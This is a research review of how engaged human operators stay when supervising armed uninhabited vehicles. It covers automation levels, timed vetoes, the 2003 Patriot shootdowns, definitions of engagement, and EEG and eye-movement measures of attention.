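# Operator engagement in the remote supervision of armed uninhabited vehicles

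## What an operator at a remote control station supervises and can veto

Operator engagement is a person's involvement in supervising an automated vehicle. It matters most when the vehicle is armed. These vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles or boats with no one on board, and an operator watches and directs them from a remote control station that may be on another continent. The operator often does little steering. Automation moves the vehicle, searches for targets and may propose an attack, which the operator can allow or stop. How useful this veto is depends on how involved the operator is when the proposal comes. In 2006 Robert Taylor, a researcher at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, identified operator engagement as a research problem, divided it into cognitive, conative and behavioural parts (roughly thinking, caring and doing), and warned that it is hard to sustain.

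Much of the vocabulary comes from NATO. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, introduced and summarized a seven-nation study of these vehicles. They preferred "uninhabited" to "unmanned" because women as well as men serve in the armed forces. They use "engage" in the military sense of attack when they reserve for a human "the ultimate decision to engage a target", but they also hope that better displays will keep operators "engaged in the mission", meaning involved in it. From here on, this report calls an attack a *strike* and uses *engagement* only for the operator's involvement.

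### A watch, and the people who keep it

An operator might spend a shift supervising one armed aircraft that reached its patrol area before the shift began and will still be there when it ends. The screens show infrared and daylight video of a road, a map, and the aircraft's speed and altitude. For three hours, nothing calls for a decision. Then the software draws a box around a truck, labels the truck a target and proposes a strike, and the operator has a few seconds to respond.

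The watch is a composite, but researchers have described the same pattern. Roy, Bovo and colleagues write in *Operator Engagement During Prolonged Simulated UAV Operation* (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle) that as automation grows, drone operators spend most of their time in long monitoring phases. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe military work in general as long inactivity broken by short bursts of urgent decisions. They expect performance to suffer in those bursts because too much information arrives while the operator is still trying to understand the new situation.

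Most crews today have more than one person. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, has a basic crew of two at its control station. The pilot controls the aircraft and also serves as mission commander, and an enlisted sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's January 2025 fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*. The 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* adds a mission coordinator "when required". A different crew near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, while the crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a satellite link.

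Long flights also require one crew to hand the aircraft to another partway through, so an operator may take over watching the road and the truck without having seen what happened there earlier in the day. Draper and colleagues count these handovers among the riskiest phases of operation, and they want incoming operators to understand the situation at least as well as the people they relieve.

A Reaper crew flies the aircraft and aims its weapons itself. Vetoing becomes the main part of an operator's job when automation takes over that work and one person supervises several vehicles, which military planners have long wanted. In 2006, when most uninhabited vehicles still needed an operator able to steer them by hand, Draper and colleagues were already discussing a move from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three. *Introduction* (Draper and van Breda, 2012) describes a successor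 NATO group that agreed on 15 technology demonstrations across eight countries, aimed mainly at having one person supervise several vehicles.

The Pentagon is now funding this idea. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a whole fleet (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the officers behind the programme, said the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He also wanted operations to run faster, which conflicts with that aim. The Pentagon was still advancing the programme in November, with a single operator directing a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*,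 2026). In Ukraine the motive is a shortage of people. Mukhina (2026) reported in *One pilot, five bombers* that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns one operator to a raid by five bomber drones.

Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single operator controlled 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. With 16, performance and situational awareness dropped significantly, whether the tempo was slow or fast. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, compares that result with air traffic control studies that found a limit of about 17 aircraft. It also notes lower limits elsewhere, and the number falls as each vehicle requires more manual work. These findings don't establish how many armed vehicles one person can safely supervise, because choosing a missile that can reach a target in time is a different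 task from judging whether an object is a target at all.

### Supervisory control and its levels

This kind of work is called supervisory control. A computer runs the vehicle through its sensors and motors, while the operator receives reports from the computer and gives it commands from time to time. Chen and colleagues list five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning what the automation should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. A veto is an intervention, and a sound one depends on the monitoring that came before it. Draper and colleagues warn that supervising a vehicle may well involve more mental workload than physically controlling it.

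Supervision comes in degrees. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation, and Chen and colleagues give a later version of it. Applied to a strike, and with neighbouring levels merged, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator must do for the strike to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Find the target and strike it |
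| 2–4 | Offers every option, a few options, or one | Choose, then act |
| 5 | Proposes a strike and carries it out after approval | Approve |
| 6 | Announces a strike and carries it out after a set time, unless the operator vetoes it | Nothing |
| 7–9 | Strikes first; informs the operator as necessary, on request, or at its own discretion | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides and strikes, ignoring the operator | Nothing |

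The important step is from level 5 to level 6, where the operator's silence goes from withholding approval to letting the computer act. The computer's abilities and the screen can otherwise be identical at both levels, apart from a countdown.

A single level rarely describes a whole vehicle. The later version of the scale comes from work that splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An aircraft might fly itself and pick out trucks without human help but still need the operator's approval before a strike (level 5).

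In 2006 Draper and colleagues thought the strike decision would have to stay low on the scale. In their view, a human had to make the final decision because it is very hard for a machine to distinguish fighters from civilians when the fighters mix with them and travel in ordinary vehicles. Some developers have since gone higher on the scale. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. At least part of the human judgment went into drawing the map, before the drone found a target.

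### The same truck under two rules

Level 5 is called *management by consent*, and level 6 is called *management by exception*. The example of the truck on the road shows how much they differ.

Under consent, the software draws its box and waits. If the operator approves, the strike goes ahead. If the operator refuses, it does not. And if the operator is talking to another unit, or looking at a different aircraft, or asleep, nothing happens and the truck drives on. Inattention costs a missed strike, which may be serious for the troops whom the truck was about to attack, but the weapon stays on the aircraft. (An operator who presses "approve" without looking is another matter. Consent gives no protection against that.)

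Under exception, the box appears with a countdown, and the strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it before the count runs out. To stop a wrong strike, the operator must notice the proposal, examine the truck, conclude that it is the wrong one and press the veto in that time. If the operator is distracted, the strike happens just as it would if the operator had checked carefully and agreed, and the log may look the same in both cases. Experiments are needed to show which rule leads to fewer wrong strikes in practice, because operators who must consent to each strike can also let wrong ones through by approving out of habit.

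The data link may fail just after the box appears. A Reaper that loses communications can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until its crew regains control, according to Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. The pending strike is harder to handle than the flying. Under consent, no approval can arrive, so the vehicle must hold its fire. Draper and colleagues describe such a vehicle, which has enough autonomy to carry on through jamming but may use force only if the operator authorises it.

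Under management by exception, what happens when the link drops depends on where the countdown runs. If it runs on the vehicle, it reaches zero and the strike goes ahead, because no veto can get through. Designers can avoid this by having the vehicle cancel every pending strike when it loses the link. But then an enemy can stop the vehicle's strikes by jamming the link, and resistance to jamming was one of the reasons for giving it autonomy.

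Management by exception has been used in war, though with a ground-based missile battery rather than a vehicle. The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes, according to Cummings and colleagues. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and crews typically left the system in this mode. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft and fired a missile at what proved to be a Patriot battery. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission.

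Patriot radars were known to show false targets when other batteries were operating close by. Cummings and colleagues judge that fifteen seconds is too short to rule out a false target and also check by other means whether a real aircraft is friendly. They link the shootdowns to the automatic mode, but the timed veto is not the only possible cause. The Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

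### What reaches the station, and what does not

A pilot on board can hear the engine change pitch, feel turbulence through the seat and catch movement at the edge of vision. An operator at a remote station senses very little of this and relies almost entirely on sight. When the link cannot carry enough data, or the cameras do not cover the scene, the operator has what Draper and colleagues call a "keyhole perspective". An operator deciding about a truck may see it clearly but not see the people walking towards it.

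The small corrections that hold an aircraft steady may have to come faster than a signal can travel to the station and back. If so, nobody can fly the aircraft by hand from the station, and it has to steady itself. Distance alone can therefore change the operator's job from flying to supervising, even if nobody is trying to reduce the crew.

Delay also reduces the time an operator has to use a timed veto. If a vehicle allows 15 seconds, and the picture takes one second to reach the station and the veto one second to return, the operator has 13 seconds to notice, judge and act. Delays can vary, so the operator may not know exactly how much time is left. When the link drops out completely, the operator can neither see unexpected events nor respond to them.

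Draper and colleagues argue that a remote crew could understand the situation better than a crew on board, because a ground station may have more bandwidth and a greater variety of sources than a cockpit. This would require displays that quickly filter and combine the extra material into something a person can take in at a glance. That is a demanding condition, because more sources help an operator who has time to consult them, and time is what operators lack most under management by exception. The argument is therefore stronger for a crew that has been following one road all afternoon than for a lone supervisor with five aircraft.

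Researchers worry most about supervisors being *out of the loop*, meaning that they have lost track of what the automation is doing and are slow to take over. Draper and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Over months or years, operators who leave the work to automation lose the skill to do it themselves. Within a single watch, operators who rely almost completely on automation are overloaded as soon as anything abnormal happens, and may then act wrongly. Draper and colleagues also link the problem to engagement, which they associate with a sense of "being there", and warn that supervisors of partly autonomous vehicles may drop out of the control loop and struggle to get back in. In 2006 they presented this as a risk to design against, but gave no measurements of how often it happens.

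To re-engage in the third hour of the watch, the operator has to work out, before the countdown ends, where the aircraft is, what has been moving on the road and why the software picked this truck.

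## The three parts of operator engagement and what they are not

In a 2006 paper for NATO, Taylor defined engagement as "cognitive/conative/behavioural task involvement". The paper arose from concern about people using lethal force from a distance, particularly when automation picks the targets and the operator can only veto them. Taylor claimed that sustained cognitive engagement is hard to provide under this arrangement.

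Taylor cited no study for this claim, pointing instead to experience in process control (the control rooms of chemical works and power stations) and on flight decks, where people have long supervised automation that rarely requires intervention. The comparison is sensible because an operator with a veto also waits a long time for a rare decision. But a pilot is aboard the aircraft and shares the risk of a crash, a plant operator watches gauges with known safe ranges, and neither has to decide whether the people in a truck are fighters. Taylor's claim is best taken as an informed guess from related fields. It also covers only the cognitive part of engagement, so it leaves open whether an operator's will fades in the same way.

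The *cognitive* part is attention and thought. The operator from the earlier example sees the truck, works out what it is doing on that road and judges whether it is a proper target. The *conative* part is the will to do this well. The *behavioural* part is whatever a colleague could observe, such as the operator zooming in, asking another unit about the truck, and approving or vetoing. Taylor separates the three terms with slashes, so it is unclear whether an engaged operator needs all three at once or whether any one counts as involvement.

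### Where "conative" comes from

"Conation" comes from the Latin for trying. Baldwin (1901), in *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology*, defined it as the "active element of consciousness", which appears in tendencies, impulses, desires and acts of volition, and wrote that in its most general form "conation is unrest". The adjective "conative" is older, and William Hamilton's editors found it in Ralph Cudworth's *Treatise on Free Will*. Baldwin preferred "conation" to "will" as the general term because people kept confusing will with volition, the act of choosing. Conation includes acts of volition, such as an operator pressing the veto, but also the wish to catch a wrong target, kept up through three dull hours.

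Psychologists used the term as one of a set of three. According to Wilhelm Wundt's *Outlines of Psychology*, a textbook of the 1890s, the German philosopher Christian Wolff divided the mind into two main faculties, knowledge and desire. From Johannes Tetens onwards, later in the eighteenth century, most writers preferred three: knowledge, feeling and desire. Plato and Kant had the same three, which are now called cognition, affection (or affect) and conation. The standard history of them is Ernest Hilgard's *The trilogy of mind* (1980).

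The move from two faculties to three separated feeling from desire. In *Conation As An Important Factor of Mind*, Huitt (1999) associates cognition with what is going on, affect with how a person feels about it, and conation with why the person acts. Huitt treats conation as the link from knowledge and feeling to behaviour, and cites a proposal that researchers predict behaviour badly from thoughts and attitudes because they omit conation. An operator could know that the truck is the wrong target, feel dread about it, and still not stop the countdown.

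Taylor's three parts replace the older scheme's affection with behaviour. Feeling, which the older scheme places under affection, moves to "conative", together with an appreciation of what a strike means morally. In another text, however, Taylor treated much the same human ability as thinking rather than willing. Taylor and John Reising wrote the opening chapter of the NATO study that Draper and colleagues summarised the same year, and there they listed what computers cannot do with information "in human cognitive terms". The list includes "feel truth" and "appreciate implications", next to understanding and applying knowledge.

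No classification would separate these abilities cleanly. Snow and Jackson (1997), in *Individual Differences in Conation*, call the division "a matter of emphasis rather than a true partition", because all human behaviour mixes the three. Huitt makes a similar point about the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are meant to measure cognition but also have a conative component.

Still, using one term for both will and moral feeling creates a practical problem. Suppose one operator badly wants to be the best in the squadron and sees the people beside the truck as shapes on a screen. Another is sick at the thought of killing them, and so looks away. Each has half of what Taylor meant by conative engagement, but a questionnaire about motivation would pick up only the first operator's ambition. From here on, this report uses *conative engagement* in Taylor's wide sense, the will to do the task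 well, with a feeling for its human and moral weight. Where evidence bears on only one half, the report uses *motivation* or *moral feeling*. Whether distance wears away moral feeling, as the British air chief marshal Sir Brian Burridge feared, is an empirical question.

### Two later definitions

Researchers who study engagement through the brain and body have used a narrower definition. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) defines engagement as "effortful investment in the service of task/cognitive goals". The paper includes engagement in its account of performance because goals and motivation drive what people do, so the will is part of it. But it treats will and thought as a single quantity, effort, which can be higher or lower. The definition leaves out moral feeling and whether the goal is good.

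This definition does make it easier to describe engagement that goes wrong. Dehais and colleagues put *perseveration*, which means carrying on with an action that no longer serves the goal, at the high end of their scale. Their example is an aircrew determined to land despite bad weather. The crew is able to fly the aircraft, and tends to try harder as the landing becomes more difficult or even impossible. They also put *inattentional blindness* and *inattentional deafness* at this end, in which people absorbed in one thing fail to see or hear another, such as an alarm. People with a larger working memory are better at dividing and sustaining attention, but this does not seem to protect them from these lapses. The studies that Dehais and colleagues cite found no link between working memory capacity and the lapses.

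An operator who has followed one suspect's truck since morning could be engaged in this way and fail to notice that a different driver got in at the last stop. Taylor worried that operators would be too little involved. In the scheme Dehais and colleagues propose, an operator can also be deeply involved but fixed on the wrong thing. They describe the scheme as conceptual, and it simplifies how the brain works, but the landing example shows that more effort does not always mean better judgment.

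*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) defines engagement still more narrowly, as the ability to mobilise cognitive resources and allocate them to a task in order to react correctly when the task requires a response. The researchers work mainly at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, with partners that include Airbus. Their definition leaves out will and feeling, and includes behaviour only as the final reaction.

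The definition has two other problems. First, a person can have an ability without using it, so an operator reading a novel still has the ability to attend to the truck. (Elsewhere in the same article, Ficarella and colleagues describe disengagement as a reduced allocation of resources, which avoids this problem.) Second, the definition begins with a call to respond, so it fits an operator who answers the software's box, but not one who notices something odd on the road and asks about it before the software has proposed anything. Under management by exception, that unprompted checking may matter most, because the operator does it before the countdown starts.

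Engagement is easier to study in the laboratory under the narrow definitions. Experimenters can vary how long people wait between decisions and record where they look, but an eye tracker can't measure whether someone appreciates what a strike means. Results about effort or attention therefore provide little evidence about the conative part of Taylor's definition, even when the paper has "engagement" in its title.

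### Workload, arousal and vigilance

An operator can be busy without being engaged. *Workload* is usually defined by the resources a person has available to meet a task's demands, according to *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, a review of research on brain signals. Workload is a much older topic than operator engagement, but it is no more settled. Dehais and colleagues counted more than 200,000 articles on it since 2000 and found that researchers still lacked a unified framework.

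When a task demands more than a person can do, workload is high but engagement falls. Dehais and colleagues illustrate this with the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. With a gap of seven places, the task exceeded people's mental capacity. Their performance fell, they withdrew effort, and activity dropped in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to hold and update the information a task needs. A supervisor with five aircraft and a strike proposal from each might give up in the same way. The review of brain signals warns that too little workload also reduces an operator's motivation and interest, which is the more likely problem when a supervisor is watching a quiet road.

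This separates engagement from the *demands* of the task. Some researchers measure workload by the effort a person puts in, and by that measure both workload and engagement would have fallen in the n-back case.

*Arousal* is the body's readiness to respond. Dehais and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension because disengaged people can be in very different physical states. When the mind wanders during an uneventful watch, arousal and engagement are both low. When people conclude that they cannot succeed and stop trying, engagement is low but arousal is high. An operator's fast heartbeat could therefore mean that they are working hard on the truck or that they have given up on identifying it in time.

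*Vigilance*, the ability to stay alert and sustain attention over time, is different from engagement. An operator who has to judge a proposal every few minutes may be tired after eight hours but still fully engaged in the work. Another may be wide awake ten minutes into a shift but thinking about something else. Ficarella and colleagues found that eye movement patterns after long waits differed from those after long periods on the task. This supports the distinction if long waits do cause disengagement, as they assumed.

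### Situation awareness, presence and trust

*Situation awareness* is knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them, and predicting what they will do. Draper and colleagues want operators to aim for the third level before they take over a vehicle. Engagement is how an operator gets this knowledge and keeps it up to date, but an operator can have either without the other. At a handover, for example, the outgoing operator may know the road, have watched the truck make the same trip twice and be able to say where it will turn, but already be thinking about the drive home. The incoming operator may be giving the screens full attention but not yet know the road or where the truck is likely to turn.

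*Presence* is the sense of "being there" that Draper and colleagues associate with engagement. They suggest that an immersive control station might keep operators involved in a mission even when they are not flying the vehicle. But presence and engagement can occur separately. A person who plays chess by post can be absorbed in the game for weeks without feeling anywhere but at home, and an operator could study a written report on the truck with the same care. An operator in a headset may feel suspended above the valley but pay attention to the scenery instead of the mission. Immersion might still help, but to find out, a designer has to measure engagement itself, not just how strongly operators felt that they were there.

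*Trust* is an attitude towards the automation, whereas engagement is involvement in the task. Draper and colleagues list trust as a separate issue, alongside vigilance and bias. The two affect each other. Ficarella and colleagues note that people who supervise very reliable automation for a long time may become complacent and disengage. But an operator who thinks highly of the software can still check every truck, out of habit or because the rules demand it, and an operator who thinks it is useless may veto every strike it proposes, right or wrong, without looking at the screen.

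### Four operators and one truck

The operator who vetoes everything would stop a strike on the wrong truck, but not because it was the wrong truck. This suggests testing whether a veto is real by asking whether the operator would stop a wrong strike *because it is wrong* and let a right one go ahead. The table applies this test to four operators who have each just seen the software draw its box.

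| Operator | Cognitive | Conative | Behavioural | Is the veto real? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks promptly without looking | Absent | Absent, or directed at clearing the screen | Clicks only | No |
| Informed and caring, but has two seconds | Present, but with no time to finish | Present | Perhaps one key press | Only if the operator had already judged the truck |
| Caring but misinformed | Present, but working from false facts | Present | Present | No |
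| Alert but indifferent | Present | Moral feeling absent | Present, as far as orders require | Where a clear rule decides the case |

The prompt clicker is the easiest case to judge but may be the hardest to detect, because someone who answers every proposal within a second would look like a model operator in a log of response times. Under management by consent, those clicks release weapons. If behavioural engagement meant only responding, this operator would count as highly engaged, so the term must also include looking, checking and querying.

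An operator who has only two seconds to respond needs more time, and more motivation would not help. The link delays in the earlier example would use up both seconds. On a faster link, the operator may have time to press a key but not to examine a truck, so a veto depends on what the operator already knows. An operator who has followed the truck for an hour and knows that it belongs to a farmer can veto at once, but one who cared just as much while watching a different aircraft's video cannot. Running out of time stops the strike under management by consent but not under management by exception.

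The misinformed operator is an awkward case for Taylor's definition because this person meets every part of it and can still approve a wrong target. The operator attends, thinks hard, cares about the people on the road and checks the truck against the intelligence file, but the file has the wrong number plate. Careful checking may even make the operator more confident if every source on the screen contains the same error. Draper and colleagues recommend that decision aids let operators assess the situation independently and also see the reasons for the automation's recommendation. This operator cannot assess the situation independently, and seeing the software's reasons would help little if the software used the same file.

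The remaining case, an alert but indifferent operator, tests whether a veto needs the conative part of engagement. Suppose the rules forbid a strike when a civilian is within a hundred metres of the target, and a child appears at fifty. The indifferent operator sees the child, applies the rule and vetoes the strike. This is a real veto, although the operator feels nothing. But the operator still has some motivation, since even someone who cares only about pay or avoiding a court martial has a reason to apply the rule. An operator with no motivation at all would have no reason to keep watching, and would eventually lose the cognitive part too. A real veto therefore needs thought, action and at least some motivation. It also needs accurate information and enough time, which the operator cannot supply alone.

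The role of moral feeling is harder to identify. It matters most when the rules leave the decision to the operator. Suppose the figure beside the truck might be a fighter or a mechanic, the rules allow a strike on a reasonable belief, and the commander is impatient. An operator who cares has a reason to use the remaining seconds to consider the doubt, and to face an argument afterwards about a refusal, while an indifferent operator has little. An officer who prefers unemotional operators could answer that strong feeling can also spoil judgment, as when the operator who was sick at the thought of killing looked away from the screen.

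## Measuring cognitive engagement from the brain and the eyes

A colleague in the next seat can't tell whether an operator who has stared at a road for three hours has been judging every vehicle on it or thinking about something else. Asking the operator would interrupt the watch, and a questionnaire after the shift relies on memory. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of thought and attention that equipment can record continuously, mainly in the brain's electrical activity and in eye movements.

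### From electrodes to an engagement index

The best-known measure is a single number computed from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce at the scalp. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome introduced the formula in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (1995), as part of NASA's work on automated flight decks. Freeman repeated their experiment with 36 students and described the procedure in more detail in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (1995).

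Freeman recorded from four places on the scalp: the crown of the head (Cz), a point behind it on the midline (Pz), and a point on either side of Pz (P3 and P4). Each recording measured the voltage difference between one of these places and a reference electrode behind the left ear. The recordings contain a mix of fast and slow waves, which a computer separates, usually with a Fourier transform. This calculates the strength, or *power*, of the waves at each frequency.

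The next step is to add up the power within bands of neighbouring frequencies. Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016), in *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, write the calculation out. If P(i, j) is the power in time window i at frequency j, and there are N windows, then

band power = (1/N) × the sum of P(i, j) over every window and every frequency in the band.

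Freeman used three bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 13 hertz) and beta (13 to 22 hertz). The computer combined the power from the four sites and divided:

engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

It calculated the first value over 40 seconds and then updated it every two seconds. The formula is based on a rough association of beta with alertness and active thought, and of alpha and theta with relaxation and drowsiness. Using a ratio also removes some differences unrelated to the brain. For example, if one person's electrodes pick up twice as much power in every band, the index stays the same.

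Suppose an operator starts the watch with beta at 6, alpha at 10 and theta at 8, in arbitrary units. The index is 6/(10 + 8) = 0.33. Two hours later beta is 5, alpha 14 and theta 11, so the index is 5/(14 + 11) = 0.20, a fall of 40 per cent. A supervisor watching the index might conclude that the operator has stopped paying attention to the road.

The index can reach 0.20 in other ways. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) states that alpha is strongest in relaxed wakefulness, especially with the eyes closed, and that theta increases in drowsiness. The table uses invented numbers to show how these changes affect the index.

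| What the operator is doing | Beta | Alpha | Theta | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the road at the start of the shift | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Daydreaming | 5 | 14 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Fighting off sleep while still trying to follow the truck | 5 | 14 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Closing their eyes to remember where they last saw the truck | 6 | 22 | 8 | 0.20 |

The operator with closed eyes is thinking hard about the task but gets the same score as the daydreamer. Looking at the three bands separately would reveal the difference, because only alpha has changed. It would not distinguish the daydreamer from the sleepy operator, who needs a break or a replacement more than a reminder to concentrate.

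### How NASA chose the formula

Pope and colleagues compared seven candidate indices of engagement by building each one into a feedback loop. In Freeman's version, participants used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target. Under negative feedback, the computer handed this task to the participant when the index was falling and took it back when the index was rising. If the index reflects engagement, manual work should raise it, the computer should then take over, and the index should fall again, so control should switch back and forth often. Positive feedback reverses this rule, so periods of manual and automatic control should last longer. The index beta / (alpha + theta) fitted this prediction best of the seven.

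According to Freeman, the original experiment had only six subjects. Freeman's larger group showed the same pattern over three 16-minute trials, and neither of the other two formulas (beta/alpha and 1/alpha) showed it consistently. Tracking was also slightly more accurate under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03.

This is reasonable evidence that the index changes when people start or stop controlling something, but weaker evidence that it falls when a person who is only watching stops thinking about the task. An operator with a veto may never touch a joystick. Moving a hand also alters the EEG, most of all over the motor areas near the top of the head. Other researchers have left out the central electrodes for this reason, but NASA's four sites included Cz, so some of the difference between manual and automatic control could have come from hand movement.

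### Later tests of the index

*Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, the review that supplied the definition of workload, takes a favourable view of the index. It cites several studies in which the index fell during vigilance tasks, and treats the fall as a sign of declining engagement. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies. In one of them, a simulation of pilots working with uninhabited aircraft, the index rose with mental workload. So the index responds to demanding work at least sometimes.

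A more direct test gave the engagement index little support. Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, analysed data from 57 people who had to click on a drifting scale whenever a marker appeared beside it. In some blocks of about five and a half minutes they did only this. In others they also tuned a radio, managed fuel tanks, or did all three tasks at once. Response times rose steeply as the researchers added work, but the engagement index hardly differed between blocks. Its clearest change was an unexpected rise from the first block to the last, although both consisted of the same dull clicking task. Participants rated their attention as lower in the last block. Across the whole group, a higher index also went with slower responses.

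The researchers suggest that the index reflects the effort needed to keep going. If so, the rise could still count as engagement under Dehais and colleagues' effort-based definition. They also suggest that people with a high index were slow to click because they were absorbed in the radio and the fuel. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result, and a supervisor still could not tell whether a high reading is good or bad. When the researchers tried to predict how many markers each person would miss, adding the index did not significantly improve a standard regression. Average response time, which can be measured without electrodes, was the best predictor.

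The pattern had appeared before in *Use of EEG Workload Indices for Diagnostic Monitoring of Vigilance Decrement* (Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews, 2014), which compared five EEG measures and recommended the lower-frequency part of the alpha band for detecting lost alertness. Bjegojević and colleagues report that the engagement index was less sensitive in that study's 40-minute task and rose towards the end. *EEG Indices of Task Engagement* also favours low-frequency alpha, along with the Task Load Index, a ratio usually computed as theta at the front of the head divided by alpha further back. Over four periods of a vigilance task, low-frequency alpha rose and the ratio fell as correct detections declined.

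That ratio has problems too. Holm, Lukander and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Brain Load from the EEG*, found that it rose both when people had more tasks to do at once and when they had been awake for longer. A high value could therefore come from a busy operator or a tired one. The engagement index also puts theta in the denominator, so more theta means less engagement, whereas Bodala and colleagues use theta from the front of the head as a sign that engagement has increased. Both uses can be right if theta has different causes in different places, but then the position of the electrodes matters as much as the formula.

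Newer studies have not settled the matter. *EEG-Based Engagement Monitoring in Cognitive Games* (2025) found that the most popular EEG engagement index did not perform best, possibly because beta activity varies between brain regions. *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* (2026) compared 37 engagement indexes in table tennis players, and most of them reliably separated rest from play. But rest and table tennis are easier to tell apart than an engaged and a disengaged operator who are both sitting still in front of a screen, which is the distinction a supervisor needs to make.

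*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) tested whether people could learn to raise their engagement index using feedback on it. Over six training blocks, the index averaged 0.70 in the group that received real feedback and 0.79 in a group that received sham feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a higher index located objects more accurately in the real-feedback group, but not in the sham group. The feedback may have failed to change engagement, so these results don't prove the index invalid, but they give little reason to expect a high index to accompany good performance in a new task.

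### What the eyes do during a long wait

The experiment by Ficarella and colleagues at ONERA and Airbus comes closer to the work of an operator with a veto, because the participants judged decisions that automation had made. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all wavered slightly. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, lasting three seconds.

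The participants had to notice this change and compare it with the previous large one. If altitude had gone up, a rise in speed meant the autopilot had acted correctly, and a fall meant it had made an error. Participants had to press one key to accept the change or another to reject it, whereas under management by exception, not responding would have counted as acceptance.

To vary engagement, the researchers varied the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds in six-second steps, assuming that people would disengage more during longer waits. Short waits were the most common, in proportions chosen so that people could not become more certain that a change was about to come as a wait went on.

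People responded more slowly after longer waits. The estimated slope was 0.0029. Ficarella and colleagues do not give its unit, but it is presumably seconds of response time per second of waiting, because in milliseconds the entire effect would be a quarter of a millisecond. The longest wait was 84 seconds longer than the shortest, so it added an estimated 84 × 0.0029 = 0.24 seconds to the response time. Their 95 per cent interval for the slope gives a difference of about 0.07 to 0.41 seconds.

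A quarter of a second is less than 2 per cent of the 15 seconds that a Patriot crew had to reject a launch. If the slowing continued at the same rate, a three-hour wait would add 31 seconds, twice the time available, but the experiment does not show that the rate stays constant beyond a minute and a half. The slowing may also have a different cause from the one the researchers had in mind. Participants had to remember the direction of the last change until the next one, and after 92 seconds some may have needed a moment to recall it.

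Average accuracy was 90 per cent, and the wait had no credible effect on it. But with only 12 people, the experiment could have missed a harmful effect. The best estimate is that accuracy fell from 90 per cent after the shortest wait to about 87 per cent after the longest, with an interval of 80 to 92 per cent around the second figure. The analysis also left out the trials in which people gave no answer, about one in ten, which would be the most serious lapses for an operator with a timed veto.

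Three cameras below the screen recorded the participants' eyes. The researchers analysed the last four seconds before each change, when there was nothing to react to, so any pattern had to come from how people were watching. They used time spent on the task to study vigilance, and compared its effect with that of a longer wait. A *fixation* is a pause in which the eye rests on one place, and a *saccade* is the jump to the next.

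| Measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saccades | Fewer | No credible change |
| Fixations | Fewer | No credible change |
| Total time in fixations | Longer | Shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More |
| Length of blinks | No credible change | Longer |
| Eyelid opening | No credible change | Narrower, but uncertain |
| Response time | Slower | No credible change |

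After a long wait, people looked around less and rested their eyes longer on each place. Later in the session, they blinked more and for longer. This difference suggests that a camera might distinguish an operator who has been idle from one who is getting tired. The change after a long wait was small. The model's estimates imply about 10 per cent fewer saccades after the longest wait than after the shortest. The evidence that the eyelids narrowed became uncertain when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between people.

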